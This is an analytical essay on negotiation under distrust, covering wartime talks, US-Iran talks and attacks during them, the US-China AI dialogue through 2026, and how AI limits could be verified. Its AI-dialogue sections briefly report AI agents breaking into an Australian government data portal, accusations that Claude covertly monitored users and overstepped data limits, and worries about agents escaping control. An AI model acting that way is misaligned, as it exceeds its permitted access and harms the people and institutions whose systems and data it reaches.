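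Before 1945, talks took place on 11 percent of war-days. They were more likely to begin, and more likely to end the war, when one side was clearly winning. After 1945, the figure rose to 28 percent, and talks began regardless of how the battles were going, though a clear trend on the battlefield still made them more likely to succeed. Min attributes the change to the United Nations and other institutions, which now make it easier to press warring states into talks. A state that gives in to that pressure may not intend to settle and may want only the side effects Iklé listed, such as extra time.

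*Negotiation as a tool of war* (McInerny, 2025) reports Min's finding that after talks fail, the fighting tends to turn in favour of the state that was attacked and the war tends to last longer. Min's earlier paper, *Negotiation in War*, associated talks since 1945 with longer wars when the attacker had the advantage. The defender may be using the pause to recover.

This does not show that outside pressure makes talks fail, because states that ask for talks themselves are probably closer to a settlement already, and outsiders may press hardest in the wars that are most difficult to end. The data may also miss recent secret talks, since the last secret contact recorded dates from 1965. The findings apply only loosely to arms races, because rivals who are not fighting cannot learn from battles who would win.

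### Attacks during talks: Iran, 2025–26

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose talks on a new nuclear agreement, with a 60-day deadline. Iran first dismissed the offer and then agreed to talk through Omani mediators. The first round took place on 12 April, and by June the two governments had planned a sixth. On 13 June, two days before that meeting, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear scientists and military leaders. Iran withdrew from the talks, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel's attack.

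Talks resumed in February 2026, after large protests in Iran and during an American military buildup nearby. *Tehran's '3 red lines'* (Hilotin, 2026) describes the round that began in Geneva on 26 February. Iran wanted recognition of its right to enrich uranium and to dilute its enriched stockpile instead of dismantling everything, and it would not discuss its missiles. The American envoys reportedly insisted that Iran destroy its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium. Even so, according to JNS's *Tehran*, Oman's foreign minister spoke of significant progress and said technical talks would resume in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei and starting a war that was still unresolved in December.

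Both attacks came while another session was scheduled. An Iranian official deciding whether to attend another meeting would reasonably consider that pattern, whatever the motive. The timing does not prove that Washington used the talks as cover, since Israel struck first in 2025, and in 2026 the two sides were far enough apart that American officials could have concluded they would never agree.

#### The price of another meeting

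The United States and Iran still negotiated after the war began. Pakistan arranged a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April, and Vice President JD Vance led a large American delegation to talks in Islamabad three days later. Those talks failed, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. In May Iran said it would not join a second round until Washington met five conditions. *Iran sets 5 conditions for new talks with US* (Demir, 2026) lists them, citing a report by Iran's Fars news agency.

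| Date | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, for a deal | Right to enrich; dilute the stockpile; no missile talks | Destroy three sites; hand over enriched uranium |
| May 2026 | Before talks: end the war on all fronts, lift sanctions, release frozen assets, pay compensation, recognise Iran's sovereignty over the Strait of Hormuz | For a deal: one nuclear site, 400 kg of uranium handed over, no compensation |
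| December 2026, before talks | Lift sanctions and the blockade; guarantee no more attacks; pay compensation | No concessions just to get a meeting |

The American terms for May also come from Fars, as relayed in *US outlines 5 conditions for Iran deal* (Dincel, 2026), so both lists come from Iran's side of the dispute. In February Iran was asking for terms to include in a deal, but by May it wanted large concessions before talks could start.

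Five weeks after Iran set those conditions, the two presidents signed the Islamabad Memorandum, which was meant to end the war. It left at least one condition unsettled, on the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. The agreement collapsed over the strait, and fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships to assert control of it. Because Iran signed with that condition open, it may be more flexible than its lists suggest, but it may also have learned from July that signing before the strait is settled does not work.

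The United States and Iran next made contact through mediators at the UN in September (Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026)). Iran proposed a seven-day plan under which Washington would lift the blockade before the strait reopened (Reuters' *US, Iran separately talk with mediators in latest bid to end war* (2026)). It also relayed seven conditions. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had warned Washington: "You want to hold talks now, and strike after your elections." He added that if Iran did not punish the United States, other countries would decide they could attack Iran too, according to the Russian magazine Profil. In October, Trump did suggest that strikes might resume after the midterm elections (Hindustan Times' *Iran says US talks 'meaningless' until 7 conditions met*).

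On 4 December Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that his country was "still ready for dialogue" even though those who claimed to favour it had "attacked us three times" during past talks. But Iran wants compensation and guarantees against further attacks before any new talks, according to The Straits Times' *Iran's president says country is ready for dialogue with US*. *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Iran also wants Washington to lift sanctions and end the blockade first. American officials told Qatari and Emirati officials on 3 December that they did not rule out talks but would not make concessions just to get a meeting. Some weeks earlier, Vance had sent Rezaei a letter through Qatar about resuming negotiations.

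Suppose Iran's leaders think talks have a 30% chance of producing a deal worth 10 units to Iran, and that an attack would do 20 units of damage. Talks are then worth attending only if they raise the chance of an attack by less than 15 percentage points. American officials could argue that refusing to talk is more dangerous, since Trump has threatened to strike if there is no deal. But Iran's leaders may still expect to be safer refusing if they think that talks make them less watchful, or that the Americans see their attendance as weakness.

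A guarantee would be more useful to Iran than compensation, but much harder for Washington to make credible. In November, according to the Greek news site Enikos, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi asked what point there was in an agreement that might be broken two months later. Another written promise would do little to ease that concern. Lifting the blockade could show some good faith, but the US Navy could restore it within days, and Washington would have given up much of its pressure to reopen the strait. Qatar's foreign ministry says it remains hopeful, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

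### Which failures were recoverable

| Failure | Time until talks | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on missiles in Europe do not convene, December 1979 | 10 months | Moscow dropped its condition |
| Strategic arms talks put off over Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | 15 months | A new US president; the quarrel had faded |
| UN Command suspends deadlocked Korean talks, October 1952 | 6½ months | Stalin's death and a Chinese concession on prisoners |
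| Soviet walkout, November 1983 | 16 months | A new negotiation with a wider agenda |
| Attack on Iran, June 2025 | 8 months | Unrest in Iran and the threat of another attack |
| Attack on Iran, February 2026 | 6 weeks, to the Islamabad talks | A ceasefire |

The governments returned to talks in every case, and soonest after the worst attack. Returning to talks is a poor measure of recovery, since a war gives both sides urgent reasons to meet. A better measure is whether they could then reach an agreement and keep it. The two arms negotiations produced treaties, and the Korean talks produced an armistice that has mostly held, but the US-Iranian agreement of June 2026 lasted three weeks.

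In the first four cases, neither government had reason to think that attending talks would expose it to a surprise attack. They distrusted each other's terms, and sometimes each other's promises, but a new concession or a different format could resolve much of that distrust. Leaving the talks also didn't end either side's interest in what it had sought from them. The Soviet Union still wanted the Pershing missiles gone after it walked out, probably more than before.

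The comparison is biased towards optimism because talks that never began leave fewer records, and some of those failures lasted much longer than the one in 1980. Iran's case is also unfinished, and it differs from the others in combining fighting, a blockade and several outside mediators. Still, it is reasonable to treat an attack during talks as the hardest of these failures to repair, because the invited state then wants protection against being attacked if it accepts another invitation.

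## US-China government talks on AI, 2023 to November 2026

The United States and China have had trouble in their talks on AI because they want to discuss different things. Washington, which has usually issued the invitations, wants to discuss the dangers of AI but not US controls on chip exports. Beijing objects to the controls and has set its own conditions, but so far it has come to the talks anyway. The talks have avoided the worst kinds of failure, since neither government has walked out or attacked the other during them.

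### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden asked Xi Jinping for talks on the risks of AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. A month later Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the White House National Security Council, said the talks were for exchanging views on risk and safety and for keeping a channel open in case it became useful. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that American "technology protection measures", which include the chip controls, were "not up for pre-negotiation". The United States set no precondition for the talks, but it excluded the subject China most wanted to raise.

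Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recounts that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. China's own summary of the meeting supports his account, since it recorded a stern objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The demand to lift export controls was a counter-offer that widened the agenda, and Washington turned it down.

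In the talks, the Americans wanted the two countries to rank the risks of military AI, exchange information on how each tests its systems, and commit to keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. Chhabra said that China did not accept the commitment on nuclear launches. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

Six months after Geneva, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites the agreement as a precedent for later ones. Washington does not seem to have given anything in return, and it tightened the chip controls again the following month. Perhaps the diplomats in Geneva had no authority to concede the point, or Beijing preferred to let Xi do so in person. The promise was also easy to make because it did not require China to give up any weapon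 or AI system. In any case, a delegation's refusal at a first meeting is weak evidence of what its leader will accept later.

### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration put AI on the agenda for the president's visit to Beijing in May 2026. By then, as Singer notes, models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

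The day before the leaders met, Singer argued that China had changed too. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Singer proposed a narrow conversation about how to test models. Each side would withhold specialist knowledge that could increase the risks, in fields such as biology, and its methods for making models disclose sensitive data. He opposed any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

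The May summit produced few public results on AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists an agreement to improve communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits, without saying which summit produced it. In July Chinese officials were still asking what the AI talks would cover, partly so that they could decide whom to send, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Their question was sensible after the mismatch in Geneva, and it suggests that a vague invitation can delay talks even when the other government is willing to attend.

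### A condition that lasted three weeks

On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published an anonymous post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The post demanded that the United States prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions. It accused Anthropic's model Claude of covert monitoring and of overstepping limits on user data. It also called for all participants to decide together what counts as a genuine security threat and what is only technological competition.

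Both sides had grievances when the post appeared. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials feared someone could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against their country and asked why the company denied China access to it for normal purposes. Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services and accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

The demand for common rules was hard to meet as a precondition, because the Trump administration would have needed a new law or the companies' consent and could not have obtained either within weeks. Agreeing to draw the line jointly would have been an even larger concession. Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, so letting Beijing help define a security threat would give it a say over those controls.

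The talks took place on 20 September, three weeks after the post, although the United States had not met the Chinese condition. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The agenda excluded chip controls, as it had in Geneva. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

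Beijing could drop the demand easily because no ministry had made it. Yuyuantantian often signals official thinking, but the government can disown what the account publishes. The word "substantive" also made this easier, since Chinese officials could say that a first exchange of views did not count. By comparison, Moscow had officially demanded that NATO revoke its 1979 missile decision, and it took about seven months to drop that demand. Beijing's condition may still have limited the substance of the talks. The modest results in September fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with neither government wanting more.

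Six American companies have since moved some way towards what the post demanded by signing a voluntary accord with the White House in late September. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The White House did not present the accord as an answer to Beijing, and voluntary audits are much weaker than audit rules. A Chinese official could still cite them to claim that the condition had been partly met.

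Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The talks had therefore moved from diplomats to the officials who handle tariffs, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. These two see each other often and report to leaders who care about the results. But the arrangement means trade disputes could disrupt the AI talks, and the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

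### The September summit

Beijing had not answered Bessent's proposal when he made it public, but accepted within the week. After Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

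The two official texts were close in substance, according to AFP's comparison in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but they differed in their wording:

| | Chinese foreign ministry | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Much the same, but of "SI" |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
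| The term "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording | The leaders agreed to use it |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the White House date, and Mint reports the Chinese comment on the wording. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new term.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, which do not yet exist, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. This difference could cause trouble in a negotiation over limits. If researchers drafted a proposal to ban superintelligence, they would mean only those future systems, but in an American government document the proposal could mean a ban on AI in general. Negotiators would need to describe the systems they meant by what those systems could do.

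The governments also differ over who should make the rules. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" but said that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said that later rounds might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments presumably want to prevent that spread, so it is probably the easiest subject on the list.

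The incident channel will only be useful if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident, and experts quoted by VOA disagree on this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, the consultant, would start with something much smaller, an agent that gets into websites without permission. A low threshold would produce more warnings but reveal more about each country's systems, while with a high one the first warning may come only after the harm is done.

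Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the affected country may not be able to tell them apart. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, makes this point about the OpenAI agents that broke into an Australian government data portal. If agents did the same to sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not an attack. A channel that already worked would at least let American officials try.

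### A speech, a declaration and a chip rule

On 10 November Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that, on Trump's instructions, the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China. He said the two governments were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, much as Singer had proposed in May. At the same dinner the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful management of differences, according to the summary in Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

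Two days later a China Daily editorial supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

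The next day, three days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule. The rule restricts the rental of chips in data centres abroad and increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This was awkward for the dialogue because Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks with China. Although chips were formally off the agenda, Chinese officials were dealing with a man who offered them a warning channel on 10 November and whose department had helped to draft the controls published on 16 November.

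The rule came eight weeks after the September talks, but it also followed allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator, had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling is a more obvious cause of the rule than anything Washington inferred from China's willingness to talk. Still, the rule shows that joining the talks did not protect China from tighter controls, and a Chinese official would have to consider that before agreeing to discuss harder issues.

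Xi still met Trump on schedule. In 2024 Chinese diplomats had used the AI talks to press for relief from the chip controls, but this time Beijing kept talking as the controls grew stricter. It may have become more worried about what American models can do, or less dependent on American chips. It may also have found that the trade talks are a better place to argue about chips. Keeping chips out of the AI talks let the dialogue survive a rule that might otherwise have ended it, but while that separation lasts, Washington cannot offer chips in exchange for concessions on AI.

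### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China published an official summary. The White House had not released one by the following day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Accounts of what the two men agreed about AI therefore differ considerably by source.

In Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account did not mention chips. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", as reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few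 results* (2026). Some coverage, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance aggregates other outlets' news, and the phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in the quoted remarks of Trump and Bessent.

| Source | What the leaders agreed on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
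| Xinhua's summary | Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for lasting human control | Official text |
| Bessent | Humans take part in military decisions; no autonomous "major military actions" | Television interview |
| Trump | "Joint guardrails", still to come | Remarks to reporters |
| BigGo Finance | "Minimum guardrails" | News aggregator |

The military agreement is plausible, since it would extend what Biden and Xi had agreed about nuclear weapons. But neither government's written account mentions it, although both recorded the nuclear promise of 2024. The Chinese foreign ministry's reference to human control covers AI in general and does not mention military limits, as Centrum.cz points out. Perhaps Xi agreed to a general principle and Bessent described its military part, or perhaps Xi said more in private than his government wanted to publish. China does not appear to have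 contradicted Bessent, but that commits it to very little.

Bessent's words also leave the scope unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then of major military actions. Another open question, raised in Centrum.cz, is whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure might come to rely on its recommendations. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the rule as Bessent stated it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring from outside would be very difficult, because an observer who sees a missile launch cannot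 tell who or what decided on it.

Trump's guardrails are harder still to assess. As KJZZ observes, nobody announced what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how each would apply them. They could be the incident channel under another name, or something new. Trump had told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, which was surprising because he had argued that regulation would help China to win. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thinks Trump now has less room to carry out whatever he promised. The new Congress might want more AI regulation than he does, though some of its members would object to making it jointly with Beijing.

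### The November round, and since

The two governments had promised to hold the dialogue again by or in November. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been meant to keep that promise, but it was not a working-level exchange. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. In a 24 November article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as due that month.

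Apparently neither government had announced by early December that the round had taken place. It may have been postponed or held privately, or the date, which came from one newspaper, may have been wrong. The silence is more noticeable because trade talks were active and public. A new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry announced the results the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. Agriculture is an easier subject, though, and officials have more reason to keep quiet about AI incidents than about farm trade.

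On 4 December Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that the latest American restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models. It also reports that Alibaba is training its next generation of Qwen on its own chips and that DeepSeek is using Huawei's. If Alibaba's model turns out well, it will show China's resilience much more convincingly than the country's small orders for the H200 do. The evidence is mixed for now, since Alibaba was speaking to investors and had reason to sound confident.

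Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and are trained with sensitive data. These rules could give China something to bargain with over the American controls. They might equally be an ordinary safety measure, which Washington would have reason to welcome given its complaints about Chinese models in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

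### Whether any of this limits development

| Meeting | Who sought AI talks | What China wanted | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US | Relief from chip controls | One exchange of views |
| Leaders' meeting, November 2024 | US, which had raised the nuclear question in Geneva | Nothing known | Humans control nuclear use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | US | A clearer agenda | Little in public |
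| Manhattan and Washington, September 2026 | US | The same rules for American companies | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both | No new condition in public | General call for human control; oral promises |

None of these results limits AI development. Only Trump's joint guardrails could in principle do so, because their content is unknown, but his stated views on regulation make that unlikely.

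The chip rule of 16 November does restrain development, and A News reports that it has already had some effect. But Washington imposed it alone, and it restrains only China. Because it is the only working limit on frontier AI in these three years, it would probably affect how Chinese officials read an American proposal for a mutual limit.

China has not proposed a mutual limit in any of these meetings either. It has complained about unequal rules and restricted chips. Both complaints concern China's place in the race, and a government could have both resolved and then build faster. Washington has not invited Beijing to limit development, so there is no direct evidence of how Beijing would respond.

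### Useful start or ceremony

Most defenders of the talks set a low standard for them. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. The analysts quoted by CBS News valued the summit's working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

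Jeffrey Prescott is much harsher. The title of his essay for Carnegie, the think tank where Singer works, accuses Trump of throwing Xi a party when he could have dealt with AI safety. He argues that history may judge the summit a "fatal blunder", in which both governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action".

The slow progress of the incident channel supports Prescott. The channel was still not operating in mid-November, seven weeks after the leaders had agreed to create it, and officials relied on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's sources. Seven weeks is not long, since Washington and Moscow needed ten to put their hotline into service in 1963. But those two governments had specified the equipment and the routes when they signed, and they did not have to define what counted as a nuclear crisis. The hardest questions about the AI channel were still open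 after both governments had announced it, and the American and Chinese companies whose systems would cause an incident have no common duty to report one.

However, Prescott's criticism assumes that the leaders could have agreed on more. If McGuire is right about how little the relationship can bear, a summit with less ceremony would have produced the same two lines about AI, or none. The ceremony may even have helped the AI talks survive. Xi went to the airport to greet Trump two days after the chip rule came out, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. A Chinese government less committed to the friendship might have cancelled the AI talks over the rule, as China suspended the nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024.

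The more worrying possibility is that the summits make both governments feel they have dealt with the problem. Chan links Trump's willingness to talk to his belief that the United States is ahead, which lets him approve discussions without fearing what they might reveal. By that reasoning, Trump's interest could fade if China caught up, just when a mutual limit would become easier to balance. Chan told AFP in The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and what the two governments have agreed so far gives little reason to disagree.

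## How the speed and secrecy of AI development change the bargain

The United States and the Soviet Union could spend years arranging missile talks because large missile forces took years to build and, by the late 1960s, each side could count the other's by satellite. AI models improve within months, and outsiders can see little of the work that improves them, so an invitation to limit frontier AI has to account for both the speed and the secrecy of development.

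### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, China's immature chip industry and an American crackdown on copying.

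Test scores make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7 percent between the top US and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's April AI Index. In October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. These figures are consistent with a lead of seven months, because a small difference in scores may take a long time to close.

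Even the gap in months depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that new models arrive every few weeks or months and seldom exactly match an earlier rival's score, so an analyst has to compare a model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a line fitted through them all. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of eight index points and four months since January 2026. But by Epoch AI's count, the frontier has been rising 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months.

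AI model rankings also change faster than governments arrange meetings. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If American officials want a larger lead before they discuss limits, they need to decide how large, or they can always find a reason to wait.

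### Months of negotiation and months of progress

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double eight and a half times in the 34 months between Johnson's letter and the opening of SALT. If models could handle one-hour tasks when the letter arrived, their successors could handle tasks of about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, when the talks began.

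| Invitation | Until talks opened | Doublings at four months each | Until a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's letter on missiles, January 1967 | 34 months | 8.5 | 64 months |
| NATO's offer on missiles in Europe, December 1979 | 10 months | 2.5 | 96 months |
| Kennedy's speech on nuclear tests, June 1963 | 5 weeks | 0.3 | 8 weeks |
| Biden's request for AI talks, November 2023 | 6 months | 1.5 | None |

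AI talks would not necessarily take 34 months to arrange. The invasion of Czechoslovakia caused much of that delay, and Kennedy's speech led to a treaty within weeks, though after years of argument about inspections. The trend may not last either. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 is closer to seven months, which would mean about five doublings in 34 months, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks above 16 hours.

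The comparison also doesn't show who would gain from delay. If both countries' models improve at the same pace, China stays seven months behind however long the talks take. The number of Soviet land-based launchers doubled only twice between 1966 and 1969, but this mattered a great deal because the American number hardly changed.

The speed of AI development affects what an invitation should contain. Suppose Washington proposed a ceiling at the level of today's best American models. Chinese companies would probably reach it in less than a year, and if talks took as long to open as SALT did, both countries would be far above it by then. It would be safer to propose a method for setting the ceiling, with dates for revising it, and leave the number to the negotiators.

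### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think states seldom limit their weapons because inspectors sent to check compliance may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. They think cheating, the obvious worry about any limit, cannot explain the rarity, since a state that wants to prove its compliance can let in as many inspectors as the other side needs.

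Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would do better by exploiting what it has learned. Suppose a state will cheat unless it faces at least a 60 percent chance of detection. If inspections become dangerously revealing once the chance of detection reaches 50 percent, no agreement is possible. If better-designed inspections could safely raise that chance to 80 percent, any level between 60 and 80 percent would work.

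In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether each was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. They could also do without inspectors if spies and satellites revealed enough. In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making warplanes. Britain refused to allow inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

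Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security office in the 1990s because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what inspectors found there. He had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Washington could easily make the same mistake if China refused to open a data centre to inspectors.

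Better procedures can make inspection safer. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, until American officials realised they could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive inspections at far fewer places. At one factory, a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

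Moscow also changed its mind because Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that their generals' secrecy was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which made inspections seem less dangerous. That fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, which is about what governments believe, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting whether China would accept inspectors, because a change of leader can alter a government's view of inspections without any new technology.

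### What inspectors could see in AI

Frontier AI looks more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships, because it has civilian as well as military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how hard it is to limit such a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so a busy data centre is not evidence of a violation.

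Chips are the easiest thing to check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if governments let inspectors in, they could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure none left. Later, chips could report their location. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

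| What to check | Possible method | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared sites | Counting, cameras | A country's total computing power and its sources of supply |
| Training runs | Audited records and data centres | The design of the model, customers' data |
| Algorithms | Access to researchers and their work | The discovery itself |
| Undeclared sites | Intelligence, informants | How the other side spies |

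Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips because a better training method is only information. A team can develop one out of sight and then train a stronger model with the same number of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a ceiling on computing power would therefore slow AI without stopping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving a negative among the main problems, though it suggests verification may be workable. China could show that a declared data centre was following the rules, but it would find it harder to show that it had no undeclared ones.

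Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a secretive state whose army runs the relevant sites than for an open one whose sites belong to private firms. On that view, the United States should find AI inspections easier to accept. But American data centres hold the leading models, which a Chinese spy would most want to steal. China has less to lose from such theft but more to lose from a count of its chips, which would show how many restricted American chips had reached the country and how well its own chip industry was doing. Washington could use both facts to tighten export controls.

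New monitoring technology may not remove this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that makes it easier to monitor compliance with an agreement can also make espionage more effective. An AI version of the 1987 sensor would have to show that a data centre was not training a forbidden model while revealing almost nothing else.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

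Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rivals could keep to a pause. The danger is a breakout, in which one of them resumes development and gains a lead before the other can respond. In his main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and the story runs as follows:

1. Both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research.
2. Their computing power keeps growing and doubles every six months.
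3. The follower secretly resumes development, using its own research and whatever it can learn from the leader's existing work.
4. If the leader finds out before the follower has caught up, it restarts its own programme. Otherwise the breakout succeeds.

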